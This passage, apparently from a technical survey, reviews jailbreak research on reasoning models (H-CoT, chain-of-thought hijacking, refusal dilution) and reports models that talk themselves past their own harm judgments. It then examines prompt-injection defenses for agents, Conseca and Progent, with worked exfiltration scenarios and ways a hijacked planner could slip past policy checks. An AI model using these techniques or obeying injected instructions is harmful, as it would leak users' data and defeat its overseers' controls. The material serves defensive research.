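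They then left the justification alone and added text that imitated the execution phase, as if the model had already decided to help. To write this text, they asked o1 related but harmless questions and copied the style of the reasoning that ChatGPT displayed. They tested 50 requests for criminal methods, all presented as teaching material, and tried each one ten times, or five times on o1-pro.

| Model | Attack success, request alone | Attack success with H-CoT |
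|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.8% | 94.6% |
| o1-pro | 1.2% | 97.6% |
| o3-mini | 8.4% | 98.0% |

The starting rates are low partly because the researchers looked for requests that o1 would refuse. But o1 also resisted DeepInception, the nested-story jailbreak, which succeeded only 1% of the time. An attack that hid the request in a cipher succeeded 32% of the time. OpenAI's training evidently helped against some older attacks.

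H-CoT appears to work because the model answers without first stating a rule. If so, even perfect recall of the policy would not have helped. The evidence is indirect because ChatGPT showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, so the researchers couldn't confirm that the full text contained no safety check. They also present their mathematical account of the attack as an analogy, not a proof.

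These models date from late 2024, and the numbers are out of date. Later models are harder to fool with imitation reasoning, at least when it sits in the user's message. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models with text that imitated the start of a compliant chain of thought. Putting it at the end of the user's message raised attack success by only 3 to 5 percentage points. Putting the same kind of text at the start of the model's own reply raised it by 35 to 41 points, and attack success on one model, Seed-OSS-36B, rose from 0.6% to 96.5%.

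The difference fits the earlier findings on self-review, where models were more lenient toward a mistake in their own part of the conversation. Developers can also act on it by not letting users of their services write the start of the model's reply. Li and colleagues list Gemini 3, Claude and DeepSeek among the commercial services that offered this feature. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can still do it.

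### Burying the request in harmless reasoning

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses the length of the reasoning instead. The attack places a harmful request at the end of a long, harmless puzzle, which the target model may spend more than five minutes solving. A second model writes the puzzle and revises the prompt based on whether the target refused and how long it reasoned. The researchers tested the attack on 100 requests from HarmBench and ran H-CoT on the same models for comparison.

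| Model | H-CoT | Chain-of-Thought Hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 65% | 94% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 66% | 100% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 11% | 94% |

The attack also succeeded every time on four other reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. It succeeded less often on GPT-5-mini, one of the newer models in the study. On 50 requests, its success rate was 72% at the minimal reasoning setting, 76% at low and 68% at high. With so few requests, those differences could easily be chance, so turning up the reasoning had no clear effect.

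To find out why the attack works, the researchers averaged the internal activations of Qwen3-14B, an open model, over harmful instructions and over harmless ones, and took the difference as a *refusal direction*. Removing this direction from the activations raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it lowered compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%. The model's decision to refuse therefore depends heavily on this one direction.

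They then gave the model the same puzzle before each request and cut off its puzzle-solving at different points, from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. As the reasoning got longer, the refusal signal weakened for harmful requests but changed little for harmless ones. The model's attention also shifted from the harmful words toward the puzzle. Attention heads are the components that determine which earlier words the model draws on. Disabling six that showed this shift weakened the refusal signal more than disabling six random ones. Zhao and colleagues call the effect of longer reasoning *refusal dilution*.

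This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most explanations of jailbreaks, because the researchers changed the internal signal and saw the behavior change. But it comes from open models, mainly Qwen3-14B, and nobody outside the companies can make the same measurements on Gemini or Claude. Length is probably not the whole explanation, since the attack worked about as well on GPT-5-mini at its minimal setting. Some of the advantage over H-CoT may come from revising each prompt after a refusal. The researchers told the major developers about the attack before publishing, so later models may resist it better.

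In an earlier trial, they gave s1-32B plain harmful requests, with no puzzle. The model complied with 27% of them when its reasoning was cut to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned normally and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason at length. Dilution might explain this too, or a model that reasons for longer may have more chances to find a reason to comply.

### Models that find their own excuses

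Two papers from October 2025 describe that behavior, and both call it self-jailbreaking. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) uses the term for any case where a model reasons its way past its safety training although the user has not tried to deceive it. For example, when asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, a model supposes that the user may be a security professional testing the shop's defenses, and then helps, although nothing in the request suggested a security test.

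The researchers tested open reasoning models from several families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 313 harmful requests. The original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time. After training in mathematics, science or programming, they did so 60% to 95% of the time. Depending on the model, the chain of thought contained at least one self-jailbreaking sentence for roughly 20% to 60% of the harmful answers. The rest had no visible excuse, so self-jailbreaking explains only part of the loss of safety.

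The models could still recognize harmful requests. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model correctly stated in its chain of thought that the request was harmful or illegal. When asked only to classify the requests, the same models got 95% to 99% right. These cases violate the joint-failure formula's assumption that the enforcer will apply a good rule once it exists, because the model reached the right judgment and then didn't act on it.

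Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, define the term more narrowly, as recognizing that a request is harmful and then overriding that judgment. By their count, such overrides accounted for nearly 80% of Qwen3-32B's unsafe answers and 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's. Their 2,000 prompts came from WildJailbreak, which the paper also uses to test resistance to jailbreaks, so attackers' disguised requests may have caused some of the overrides.

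In 57% to 59% of cases, the model overrode the judgment by deciding that it could answer as long as it added a warning. In another 37% to 41%, it assumed good intent. The few remaining cases involved faulty logic, often about contradictory conditions in the prompt.

Yong and Bach have fairly good evidence about the cause, at least for one model, s1.1-7B. Its developers had trained it on 1,000 examples of scientific reasoning, none of which contained the usual phrases about fiction, education or curiosity. Measurements of its internal state showed that this training had made it much more willing to comply with harmful requests. In 102 self-jailbreaking cases, the researchers also had the model rewrite the sentence containing the excuse until the excuse was gone. The original sentences had lowered the model's internal measure of harmfulness and raised its willingness to comply, while the replacements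 had almost no effect on either. When the researchers raised the harmfulness signal again after an excuse, the model refused more often.

The excuse therefore changes what the model does next, rather than only justifying a decision already made. But most of these models had no training in safety reasoning, so the rates above do not apply to o1 or its successors.

### Training against the excuses

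Yong and Bach's remedy adds a small amount of training similar to deliberative alignment. They retrained s1.1-7B on its original examples plus 50 more, in which a model uses AI companies' usage policies to reason about a request. The retrained model refused over 95% of harmful requests and did as well as before on mathematics and science. Around 37% of its safe answers still contained a self-jailbreaking sentence, so the training made the model less likely to act on such sentences but did not stop it from producing them.

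Mao and colleagues rewrite a model's reasoning at the point where it goes wrong. In *safety recomposition*, the model keeps its initial recognition of harm but replaces the analysis and plan that follow. In *safety backtrack*, it keeps the faulty analysis and adds a self-check that corrects it. The researchers then train the model on the rewritten reasoning. The table shows average results for Qwen3-32B on five tests of harmful requests and four tests of mathematics, science and programming. STAR-1 and SafeKey are earlier safety training methods.

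| Training | Average attack success | Average reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 85.8 |
| STAR-1 | 14.9% | 77.0 |
| SafeKey | 9.6% | 75.0 |
| Safety backtrack | 9.9% | 83.6 |
| Safety recomposition | 6.1% | 84.9 |

Both new methods preserved most of the model's ability, unlike the older ones. Safety backtrack depends on training that includes the faulty reasoning but gives the model no credit for reproducing it. Without this precaution, the success rate of PAIR, the automated prompt-rewriting attack, rose from 27% to 60% on the 8-billion-parameter model. PAIR succeeded 17% of the time against even the best version of the larger model. The safety tests in this comparison count only harmful answers, so they don't measure how often the retrained models refuse harmless questions.

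Safety training also works better when a request states the harm outright. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) hid the parts of a harmful request in different places in a long text. Two safety-trained versions of a small DeepSeek model refused every time when they only had to find the request, but less reliably when they had to assemble it from the parts. A model is unlikely to recall the right rule until it has worked out what the user wants.

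### Better averages and a readable record

Explicit reasoning can still make models safer on average, which is the main argument for it. The three safest of the 32 open models that Li and colleagues tested were all reasoning models: GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B. The ranking is demanding because it uses each model's worst result across several attacks on its reasoning.

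The paper credits the models' capacity for reflection, but two of its other results don't fit that explanation well. The distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, which learned to reason from a larger model, were less safe than the models they started from. Gemma-3-27B, which doesn't write a chain of thought, ranked among the top five. Together with Yong and Bach's results, this suggests that what a model learned to reason about matters more than whether it reasons. Training a model to reason seems to help if the training includes safety, and can do a lot of harm otherwise.

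A good average is also no guarantee against adaptive attacks, as H-CoT showed with o1.

The other advantage is that the chain of thought leaves a record, without which OpenAI would have had trouble discovering the invented policies. GPT-5 could also identify the chains of thought that contained self-jailbreaking. Judged against the researchers' own reading of 250 examples, it found 93% of the chains of thought that contained it, and 94% of those it flagged were correct.

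A monitor that raised an alarm at every excuse would still flag more than a third of the retrained s1.1-7B's safe answers, and it would miss harmful answers that came without an excuse. OpenAI also warns that chains of thought may not be fully legible or faithful to the model's reasoning, now or in the future. If a company displays the chain of thought, attackers can read it too, as Kuo and colleagues did. Hiding it helps only partly, since text they had modeled on o1's reasoning also worked on a version of o3-mini that didn't show its own.

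### Checking the recalled rule against the official text

Since the official policy exists, a developer could check the rule in the chain of thought against it before releasing an answer. None of the experiments above tested this check, but the failures they found give some idea of what it would achieve.

This check would catch the refusal of the university applicant's request, assuming OpenAI's policy doesn't ban study plans. It should also catch a rule the model remembers without its exceptions, or one the company has changed since training. If the developer required every chain of thought to state a rule, the check could also flag answers where the model skipped that step, as it seems to under H-CoT. But an attacker might then get the model to state the rule and ignore it.

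The comparison would miss most self-jailbreaking. A model might correctly recall the ban on helping thieves, then wrongly assume that the user is a security tester or decide that a warning is enough. In either case, its rule matches the official one. The developer could add a second check for assumptions that nothing in the prompt supports. That would catch an excuse the model invented, but not one that a dishonest user supplied, such as the teaching scenarios in Kuo and colleagues' requests.

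Ordinary code can match exact quotations against the official policy, but in OpenAI's example o1 paraphrases the policy. Checking whether a paraphrase is accurate takes a second model, and the chain of thought that this model reads may repeat text that the attacker wrote for it. A developer who uses a second model anyway may do better to give it the official policy, the request and the answer, and leave out the recalled rule. That judge could catch cases where the first model recalled a rule correctly but misapplied it. It would still have the weaknesses of any judge that reads an attacker's text, which is one reason designers of agents prefer to have code enforce the policy where they can.

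## A policy written before the agent reads untrusted data: Conseca

The right policy for code to enforce changes with each request. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), both at Google, propose a system called Conseca, in which a language model writes a new policy for each request before the agent reads anything an attacker might have written.

### From request to policy

Conseca adds two steps to an ordinary agent, one that writes the policy and one that checks each action.

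1. The user makes a request. A program sends it to the policy-writing model, along with documentation for the agent's tools, some example policies and the trusted context that the developer has chosen.
2. The model writes a policy. For each tool, the policy specifies whether the agent may use it, what conditions the details of the call must meet, and the reason in plain English.
3. The *planner*, the part of the agent that works on the task, proposes an action. It can read everything, including hostile emails.
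4. Ordinary code compares the action with the policy. If the policy allows the action, the *executor* runs it. Otherwise, the code sends the planner a refusal with the stated reason, and the planner can try something else.
5. The planner reads the result and proposes the next action, until it finishes the task.

The policy lists what the agent may do and forbids everything else. It stays the same for the whole task, unlike the policies in the next section. Writing the policy can add several seconds to each request, depending on the model's size.

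The prototype used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the planner. Gemini also wrote the policies, apparently in the same version, which would mean the model wrote its own rules in the strict sense.

### A policy for answering urgent email

In the paper's main example, a user named Alice asks the agent to get her unread work emails and respond to any that are urgent. The policy author knows the usernames and email addresses on the system, and that Alice is the current user. It forbids deleting emails, because the task doesn't involve deletion. It allows sending them under three conditions:

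- The sender's name contains "alice".
- The recipient's address contains "@work.com".
- The subject contains "urgent".

The original conditions are regular expressions, which describe patterns of text. They would stop the agent from forwarding Alice's password-reset emails to an ordinary outside address, however convincing the hostile email was.

But the conditions don't quite match the reason the model wrote for them, that the recipient must be on the list of work addresses. The pattern accepts any address at work.com, even one that isn't on the list. It also accepts longer addresses that contain "@work.com", and an attacker might be able to register a domain that allows such an address. The third condition is too strict, because it blocks a reply to an urgent message with the subject "Server down". Nothing limits the body of the email, so the agent can send anything it has read to anyone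 at the company.

This short policy is only an illustration, and a developer could tighten its patterns, but it has both a gap that could let harm through and a condition that blocks legitimate replies. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that regular expressions are complicated and suggest replacing them with a simpler language for conditions such as "starts with" or "equals".

### Two separate protections

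The first protection is that the model writes Conseca's policy before the agent reads the hostile email, so the policy author never sees the attacker's text. By contrast, HiddenLayer's injection got past OpenAI's Guardrails because the judge read the same web page as the model it guarded.

The second is that code enforces the policy, so even if a sentence in an email changes what the model does, it can't change the result of comparing an address with a pattern.

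Conseca needs both to isolate the model that writes the policy and to enforce the policy in code. If that model had read the hostile email, it might have written a policy that allowed the forwarding, and the code would have enforced it. If the model were isolated but its policy were only added to the planner's prompt, the planner could ignore it, as models ignored safety reminders in Hu and Hooi's tests.

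An injection that misleads the planner has no direct way to mislead the model that writes the policy. This removes one cause of correlated failures in the joint-failure formula, but both models may still fail to recognize that the same command is dangerous.

Conseca also protects only against attackers other than the user. It trusts the user's request completely, so it offers little protection against jailbreaks, and hostile text that a user pastes into the request reaches the model that writes the policy.

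CaMeL, the earlier defense with fixed rules about payments, isolates the planner from untrusted text. Conseca isolates only the model that writes the policy, so a developer can add it to an existing agent with few changes to the planner. But injections can still reach the planner, so the policy has to limit the damage.

### The prototype test

Tsai and Bagdasarian built an agent that could manage files and email on a Linux computer. They created ten users, filled their folders and mailboxes, and wrote 20 tasks, such as backing up important files by email or reporting which logs contain personal information. Each task required several tool calls and some judgment. The researchers ran each task five times under each of four policies.

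| Policy | Average tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Permissive (everything except deletion) | 12.2 | No |
| Restrictive (no action that changes anything) | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The agent completed about two fewer tasks out of 20 with Conseca than with no policy. It could usually take notes for an agenda and summarize emails when it had no policy, but not with Conseca. According to the paper, policies blocked steps that weren't strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file before writing to it, and this simple agent couldn't find another way. A better planner might complete some of these tasks. Six other tasks were too long or too difficult for the agent under any policy.

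The two fixed policies are weak baselines. Every task required writing something, so the restrictive policy was bound to score zero. The permissive policy blocked only deletion, so it could not stop the agent from forwarding email. A more useful baseline would have been a fixed policy that a person had carefully written for an office assistant, such as one that allows email only to known contacts.

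The agent usually completed the task of removing duplicate files under the permissive policy, even though that policy banned deletion. Either the scoring was lenient or the agent removed the files another way. It had access to the Linux program "find", which can delete files as well as search for them. If the agent used such a workaround, the policy failed to cover every way of taking an action, as in Li and colleagues' tests of coding agents.

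To test security, the researchers planted an email from an employee that asked for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to be forwarded to a certain address. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorize emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding for every task except one that told the agent to carry out the requests in urgent emails.

In the paper, the forwarding address belongs to work.com, but in their conference talk Tsai and Bagdasarian describe an unknown attacker's address. The urgent-email policy above would normally block an outside address, but it would apparently allow the work.com one if the forwarded message had "urgent" in its subject. So the policies in the test must have been stricter than the published example, or the subjects must not have contained "urgent".

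Conseca has had very little adversarial testing. The researchers used one planted message, reported no attack success rate, and didn't try to influence the policy author or find harmful actions that the policy allowed. They call the results preliminary and say that a proper evaluation would need data from real agents and deliberate attacks. Other researchers don't seem to have done this testing either. According to *guardscope* (2026), a study of which actions such controls check, the only published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor used a single attack template against a different system, Progent.

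### Choosing what to trust

The developer decides which information counts as trusted context. More context allows a more precise policy, but each additional item gives an attacker another possible way to influence the model that writes the policy. For example, if the context includes the address of Alice's team, the policy can limit the agent to that address. If it includes only the company's domain, the policy has to allow every address there or none.

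The prototype trusted file and folder names, email addresses and categories, the username, and the date and time. Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that an email address can be long enough to contain instructions. They suggest that a developer might trust addresses from a monitored domain, where strangers can't create accounts.

File names seem riskier. A stranger who sends an attachment chooses its name, and one of the 20 tasks asks the agent to copy attachments into folders in the user's home directory. On the user's next request, the policy author could read that name in the folder listing, even though Conseca's first protection depends on the author never reading an attacker's words. A file name leaves little room for an injection, and nobody has tested whether one would work.

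Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest asking users which context to trust, at least in broad terms, or converting tool results into a restricted format that can't carry instructions. In their talk, they list how to define trusted context as an open question.

### Requests that depend on unread data

Isolation also prevents the policy author from learning what some requests involve. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email. The manager may want a meeting moved, a file deleted or a report sent to a client. The policy author can't read the email, so it has to allow a wide range of actions or block some that the tasks need.

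The exception in the planted-email test was a request of this kind. The user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in urgent emails. One such email said to forward messages, and Conseca allowed the forwarding, which was arguably correct given the request. The model that wrote the policy could not distinguish a real colleague's instruction from a planted one, because it had access to neither.

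A second example, from the talk, shows a milder version of the problem. Alice asks the agent to forward emails about urgent vulnerabilities to the engineer on call. The policy allows forwarding to anyone at work.com, presumably because the trusted context didn't include the engineer's name. A developer could fix this by adding the on-call schedule to the trusted context, but can't anticipate every such fact.

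### Enforcing a mistaken policy

Conseca guarantees that no tool call runs outside the current policy, provided the developer has connected it correctly and the enforcement code works. As with any reference monitor, the policy itself can still be wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026), a paper on another rule-based guard for agents, warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness".

*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) describes Conseca as a deterministic enforcer with a non-deterministic policy. The model that writes the policy isn't deterministic, so the same request could receive different permissions on different days.

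Experiments on related systems give some idea of the harm a loose policy can do. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a program that turns a written policy into code that checks tool calls. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks succeeded about 45% of the time without the program. With it, the benchmark counted no successful attacks, but it didn't count some payments that injected instructions had diverted to payees the user already knew. On the travel tasks, an injected calendar event got through because the condition in the code was weaker than the policy clause it was meant to represent. The recipient condition in Alice's policy has the same flaw.

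Policies that are too restrictive may be a more common problem. *ActGov* (2026) compared policies that several models wrote after learning from sample tasks. Attack success stayed below 0.7% whichever model wrote the policy, but the number of tasks the agent could complete varied considerably. With policies from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the agent completed 53% of tasks when there was no attack and 43% when there was. Policies from Qwen3.6-Flash and MiniMax-M2.5 were more restrictive. When the researchers used policies from one benchmark on another, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed far fewer tasks.

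These policies came from training examples rather than a single request, so the figures don't apply directly to Conseca. But they suggest that a developer who measures only attack success will see little difference between a good policy author and a poor one.

### A hijacked planner that obeys the policy

The most serious objection to Conseca concerns an attacker who doesn't need to break the policy. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, call this *adversarial planning*. Their argument has three parts:

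- The planner reads untrusted text, so a prompt injection can take control of it.
- The planner and the policy author are both language models and have much of the same information, so the hijacked planner can predict what the policy will allow.
- Conseca checks each action separately. The planner can therefore propose a series of steps that each look harmless but together achieve the attacker's goal.

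Alice's policy, for example, lets the agent read her mail and send messages to work.com addresses with "urgent" in the subject. Suppose the attacker has taken over a colleague's work.com account and sends her a hostile email. A hijacked planner could then copy the contents of her password-reset emails into an "urgent" message to that account. The task requires both reading mail and answering colleagues, so no rule about either action alone would stop the leak without also stopping the task.

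Villa and colleagues make this argument without having run the attack. Their second step may not be necessary, because Conseca gives the planner the reason for a refusal. The planner could learn the policy by trying different actions, and the prototype allows up to ten failed commands in a row before it stops. *guardscope* mentions an attack called causality laundering, which extracts information from refusals in this general way.

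This objection is limited, because every step still has to pass the check. If the policy forbids all sending, no sequence of permitted steps can send the emails, as long as the tools do only what their documentation describes. The danger is greatest when a task requires both private data and a way to send it out. Sixteen of the 20 test tasks involve sending email, but in many of them the user is the only recipient, and a good policy would allow no others.

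Tsai and Bagdasarian had already noted that Conseca can't distinguish sending one harmless email from flooding someone's inbox. They propose rules that cover whole sequences of actions, such as allowing a reply only if the sender asked for one. These rules are hard to write because an agent can carry out a task through many sequences of actions, with no fixed limit on their length.

Villa and colleagues describe two systems that address parts of the problem. In ControlValve, a model writes a graph of the permitted sequences of steps before the task begins. Code checks each step against the graph, and a model then judges whether the step's content follows further written rules. FIDES labels data by how confidential and how trustworthy it is, and tracks the labels as the agent works. It could block the message to Alice's colleague because the password-reset emails are labeled confidential.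 But ControlValve's graph may be too permissive, and people have to assign FIDES's policies to tools by hand.

### Is the policy author safe?

Villa and colleagues also object to using one language model to protect another. They call this an "LM-to-secure-LM" paradox, because the defense is vulnerable to the same kind of attack as the model it protects and so gives attackers another target. They argue that Conseca implicitly assumes the model that writes the policy is safe, and that this undermines its guarantees.

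They are right about the assumption, but Tsai and Bagdasarian state it openly by listing the policy generator among the components that Conseca trusts. They also name two fundamental limitations, which are the policy author's limited context and its limited understanding of users and social norms.

The model that writes Conseca's policy is less exposed to prompt injection than the planner, because the email that hijacks the planner doesn't reach it. The charge that a model used as a safeguard is as vulnerable as the model it protects applies fully to judges that read the attacker's text, but it applies to Conseca only when hostile text gets into the trusted context. The policy-writing model can also make mistakes without any attack, which is probably the more common problem, and a hijacked planner may then be able to use those mistakes.

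### Reasons, audits and approval

The model that writes the policy can make mistakes, so Conseca lets people check the policy. Each rule comes with a reason in plain English. A developer can ask the user to approve the policy before the agent starts, and can keep a log for the user, the developer or an outside expert to audit.

How useful the reasons are depends on whether they match the rules. In Alice's case, a user who read only the reason would think they were approving a policy limited to addresses on the work list, while the code enforced a looser one. The paper leaves this comparison to experts, "perhaps automated", and suggests that a program might be able to verify the match if the reasons had a structured format. If the automated expert were itself a language model, its safety would also be in question, though it could at least work without seeing the hostile email.

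Tsai and Bagdasarian argue that frequent confirmation requests tire users and lead them to grant too much. They expect approving one policy per task to be less tiring than answering repeated questions about individual actions, but they haven't tested this, and their prototype didn't interact with users about policies. An audit after the task can improve later policies, but it can't undo actions already taken, such as sending an email.

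For high-risk actions such as unlocking a door, the Conseca paper expects developers to add expert-written policies, a confirmation request, or both. This would limit the damage from a bad policy, because the model could no longer grant those permissions alone. The paper also suggests storing policies for common situations so that experts can review them in advance (see the section on independent checks).

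### Conseca in Google's coding agent

Google added Conseca to Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent, in version 0.31.0. The release notes date that version to February 27, 2026, and don't list Conseca among its highlights.

The feature is off by default. According to the Gemini CLI settings page, it uses a language model to "dynamically generate and enforce security policies for tool use", based on the user's prompt. In the research design, the model only writes the policy and code enforces it. If the product also uses a model to judge each action, it loses the second protection, because an attacker who influences a proposed tool call could include text for that model to read. The description may be imprecise, and the page gives no further detail.

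Gemini CLI can keep a record that could support audits. Its *Observability with OpenTelemetry* lists a log entry for each Conseca verdict, with the decision and, optionally, the reason and the tool's name. Like Conseca itself, this logging is off by default, so a user who wants both must turn on two settings.

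## A policy rewritten during the task: Progent and DRIFT

A policy that stays the same for the whole task can't use anything the agent learns during it. Both payment examples in the March 2026 position paper by Xiang and colleagues require the policy to change partway through. When the user asks the agent to pay Joe back for flowers, the first policy has to leave the amount open. Once the agent has found the price in a reliable source, a new policy could allow only a payment of that amount. In the other example, the agent has to pay a bill that arrived by email, so the policy would have to add the payee named in the bill.

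Even a policy tailored to the request can block legitimate work. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack and add them to the necessary channels, and says the details are in a message from Bob to Alice. The tightest correct policy would list one person and a few channels, but the agent has to read the message to learn which. An ordinary fault can cause the same problem. In another of Xiang and colleagues' examples, an agent tries to fetch sales figures from a billing service, gets an error because the service has moved to a new address, and has to look up that address.

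A plan can include branches only for failures that someone foresaw, and an attacker who controls the error message may be able to choose which branch runs. If the policy instead changes during the task, outside data influences what it says. Xiang and colleagues call this a "security paradox". Two systems, Progent and DRIFT, try to separate legitimate policy changes from hostile ones.

### Progent's rules and updates

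*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes and rewrites the policy and ordinary code enforces it. In the May 2026 version, a policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on the call's arguments, such as the recipient of an email. A condition can compare numbers, check whether a value is on a list, match a text pattern, or combine such tests with "and", "or" and "not".

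Before each tool call, the code checks the rules that forbid uses of that tool, then the rules that allow them, and applies the first rule whose conditions hold. If no rule applies, it blocks the call, so the rule author doesn't have to foresee every harmful action. After a block, the agent normally gets a message with the reason and a reminder of the user's request, and can try something else. A rule can also stop the agent or refer the decision to the user.

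The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools. After each tool call, it can update the policy in two steps:

1. One model call decides whether the policy might need to change. It sees the request, the tools and the latest tool call, but not the result, which might contain an injection.
2. If the answer is yes, another call reads the result and the current policy, and writes a candidate for the new policy.

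The first step limits how often the attacker's text reaches the rule author. The attacker can still influence the rule author indirectly, because an agent that has already read hostile text may have chosen the tool call. In the second step, the rule author reads the attacker's text in full.

An earlier version of Progent relied on these two prompts to keep out hostile updates. In their March 2026 analysis, Villa and colleagues objected that this defense still depended on the model correctly filtering malicious instructions out of tool results, and that the model might relax the policy by mistake. Xiang and colleagues made much the same criticism.

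### Checking an update with a solver

Shi and colleagues' answer is a check that works even if an injection has taken over the model that writes the update. Let P be the current policy, P′ the candidate, and A(P) the set of all tool calls that P allows. The code applies the candidate automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one did not. Such an update is a *narrowing*. Any other update is an *expansion* and needs approval, even if it removes more permissions than it adds. Changing the only permitted recipient from Alice to Bob is an expansion, because the agent could not write to Bob before.

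The code compares the two sets with an *SMT solver*, because the number of possible messages is practically endless and they can't all be listed. SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories". The solver is a program that works out whether any values could make a set of logical conditions true. The conditions may involve numbers, text and other kinds of data.

For a given tool with arguments v, let Φ_P(v) mean that no forbidding rule in P applies to the call and at least one allowing rule does. The update is a narrowing if, for every tool,

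Φ_P′(v) ⇒ Φ_P(v) for all v.

In effect, the solver looks for a counterexample, a call that P′ allows and P blocks. If P allows Slack messages to anyone and P′ allows them only to Alice, there is no counterexample. If the policies are swapped, a message to Bob is a counterexample.

Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can therefore only shrink or stay the same:

A(P⁽⁰⁾) ⊇ A(P⁽¹⁾) ⊇ A(P⁽²⁾) ⊇ …

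Shi and colleagues call this property *monotonic confinement*. It answers Villa and colleagues' objection for new permissions, because a fooled model can propose one but can't put it into effect. Villa and colleagues had recommended that a separate model, isolated from the agent, evaluate updates. The solver checks less than that model would, but with more certainty. It establishes whether a permission is new, but not whether the user's task justifies it, so a person or another program still has to approve the expansion. If the developer sets Progent to approve every expansion automatically, the objection still applies.

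### From P1 to P5

In the paper's running example, the user asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email from Alice with the subject "TODOs for the week". When the agent reads the email, it finds a request to summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack. One of those emails contains an injection telling the agent to forward the inbox to an outside address.

| Policy | What has just happened | What the agent may do | Type of update |
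|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | The user has made the request | Search for the email with that sender and subject | None (first policy) |
| P2 | The agent has found the to-do list | Also read emails, look up Slack details and send Slack messages | Expansion, needs approval |
| P3 | The agent has learned that the user's Slack name is "alice" | The same, but with Slack messages only to "alice" | Narrowing, automatic |
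| P4 | The agent has read 20 emails, including the hostile one | The same as P3 | No change |
| P5 | The agent has tried to email the inbox to the attacker | The same as P4 | No change |

P4 can stay the same as P3 for two reasons. If the rule author detects the injection, it proposes no new permission. If it follows the injection, it proposes a rule that allows sending email, but the solver identifies this as an expansion and the approver can refuse it. The agent follows the injection and tries to send the inbox by email, but P4 has no rule that allows this, so the code blocks the call. The agent then posts the summary to Slack, as P5 permits.

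This outcome depends on the approver accepting P2 and refusing the attacker's addition, even though both proposals come from text in an email and the solver classifies both as expansions. Refusing every expansion would stop the task at P1, while accepting every expansion would allow the inbox to be leaked if the injection fooled the rule author.

### What Progent's results measure

Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule author, so the model wrote its own rules in the strict sense. On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB (Agent Security Bench), which has ten agent scenarios and five attack templates, 70.3% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 3.9% with it.

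In these headline runs, every expansion was approved, to imitate a careless user. The solver's verdict never stopped an update, so the results don't test the solver's guarantee. They show that GPT-4o usually chose suitable permissions and that the benchmarks' standard injections seldom led it to grant harmful ones.

A further experiment on AgentDojo varied how Progent handled updates.

| Setting | Attack success |
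|---|---|
| No defense | 39.9% |
| First policy kept for the whole task | 2.5% |
| Updates allowed, every expansion approved | 1.0% |
| Updates allowed, every expansion refused | Slightly below 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The first policy accounts for most of the reduction. Allowing updates improved security further, even when Progent approved every expansion, presumably because some updates narrowed permissions to particular values, as P3 does with the Slack name. Updates also let the agent complete more tasks than the fixed policy did. Refusing expansions made little difference to attack success because GPT-4o rarely proposed harmful ones. Refusing them would matter more if the model writing the rules were easier to fool.

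The 0% for human review depends on the researchers' assumption that the user would never give the agent unrestricted use of a sensitive tool, such as the one for sending money, and would reject any expansion that added a malicious address. A real user may not know that an address is malicious.

Only 6% of updates were expansions that needed approval. Because this is a share of updates rather than tasks, it doesn't show how often a user would be interrupted. AgentDojo also has few tasks that require a change of plan. Tasks like the to-do list would need approvals more often.

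On ASB, most of the successful attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the user needed. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could tell the two apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust. Manually written rules that used this knowledge reduced the attack success rate to zero.

### Harm that needs no new permission

The solver compares each policy with the one before it, but nothing checks whether P1 matches what the user wanted. If P1 already lets the agent email anyone, later policies can keep that permission without any expansion. Monotonic confinement then holds even if the agent leaks the contents of the user's inbox.

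Developers can limit such mistakes with *generic policies*, which people write in advance for every task. If a generic policy forbids a call, the model's own policies cannot allow it. In the AgentDojo runs, the researchers used generic policies only to allow harmless read-only tools, so the results don't show how much a few well-chosen prohibitions would add.

An attacker can also do harm within a correct policy. If the policy for repaying Joe leaves the amount open, an attacker can inflate the payment without a policy update. Shi and colleagues place attacks of this kind outside Progent's scope, giving the example of an attacker who tricks the agent into favoring one of several valid products. They therefore left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent toward a different hotel, arguing that someone who controls the hotel information could mislead a person just as well. Progent also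 doesn't prevent false statements in the agent's text. In the running example, a hostile email could put a lie into the Slack summary without any forbidden tool call.

If the user mistakenly approves an expansion, the new permission counts as part of the old policy when the solver checks the next update. The attacker then keeps that permission unless a later narrowing happens to remove it.

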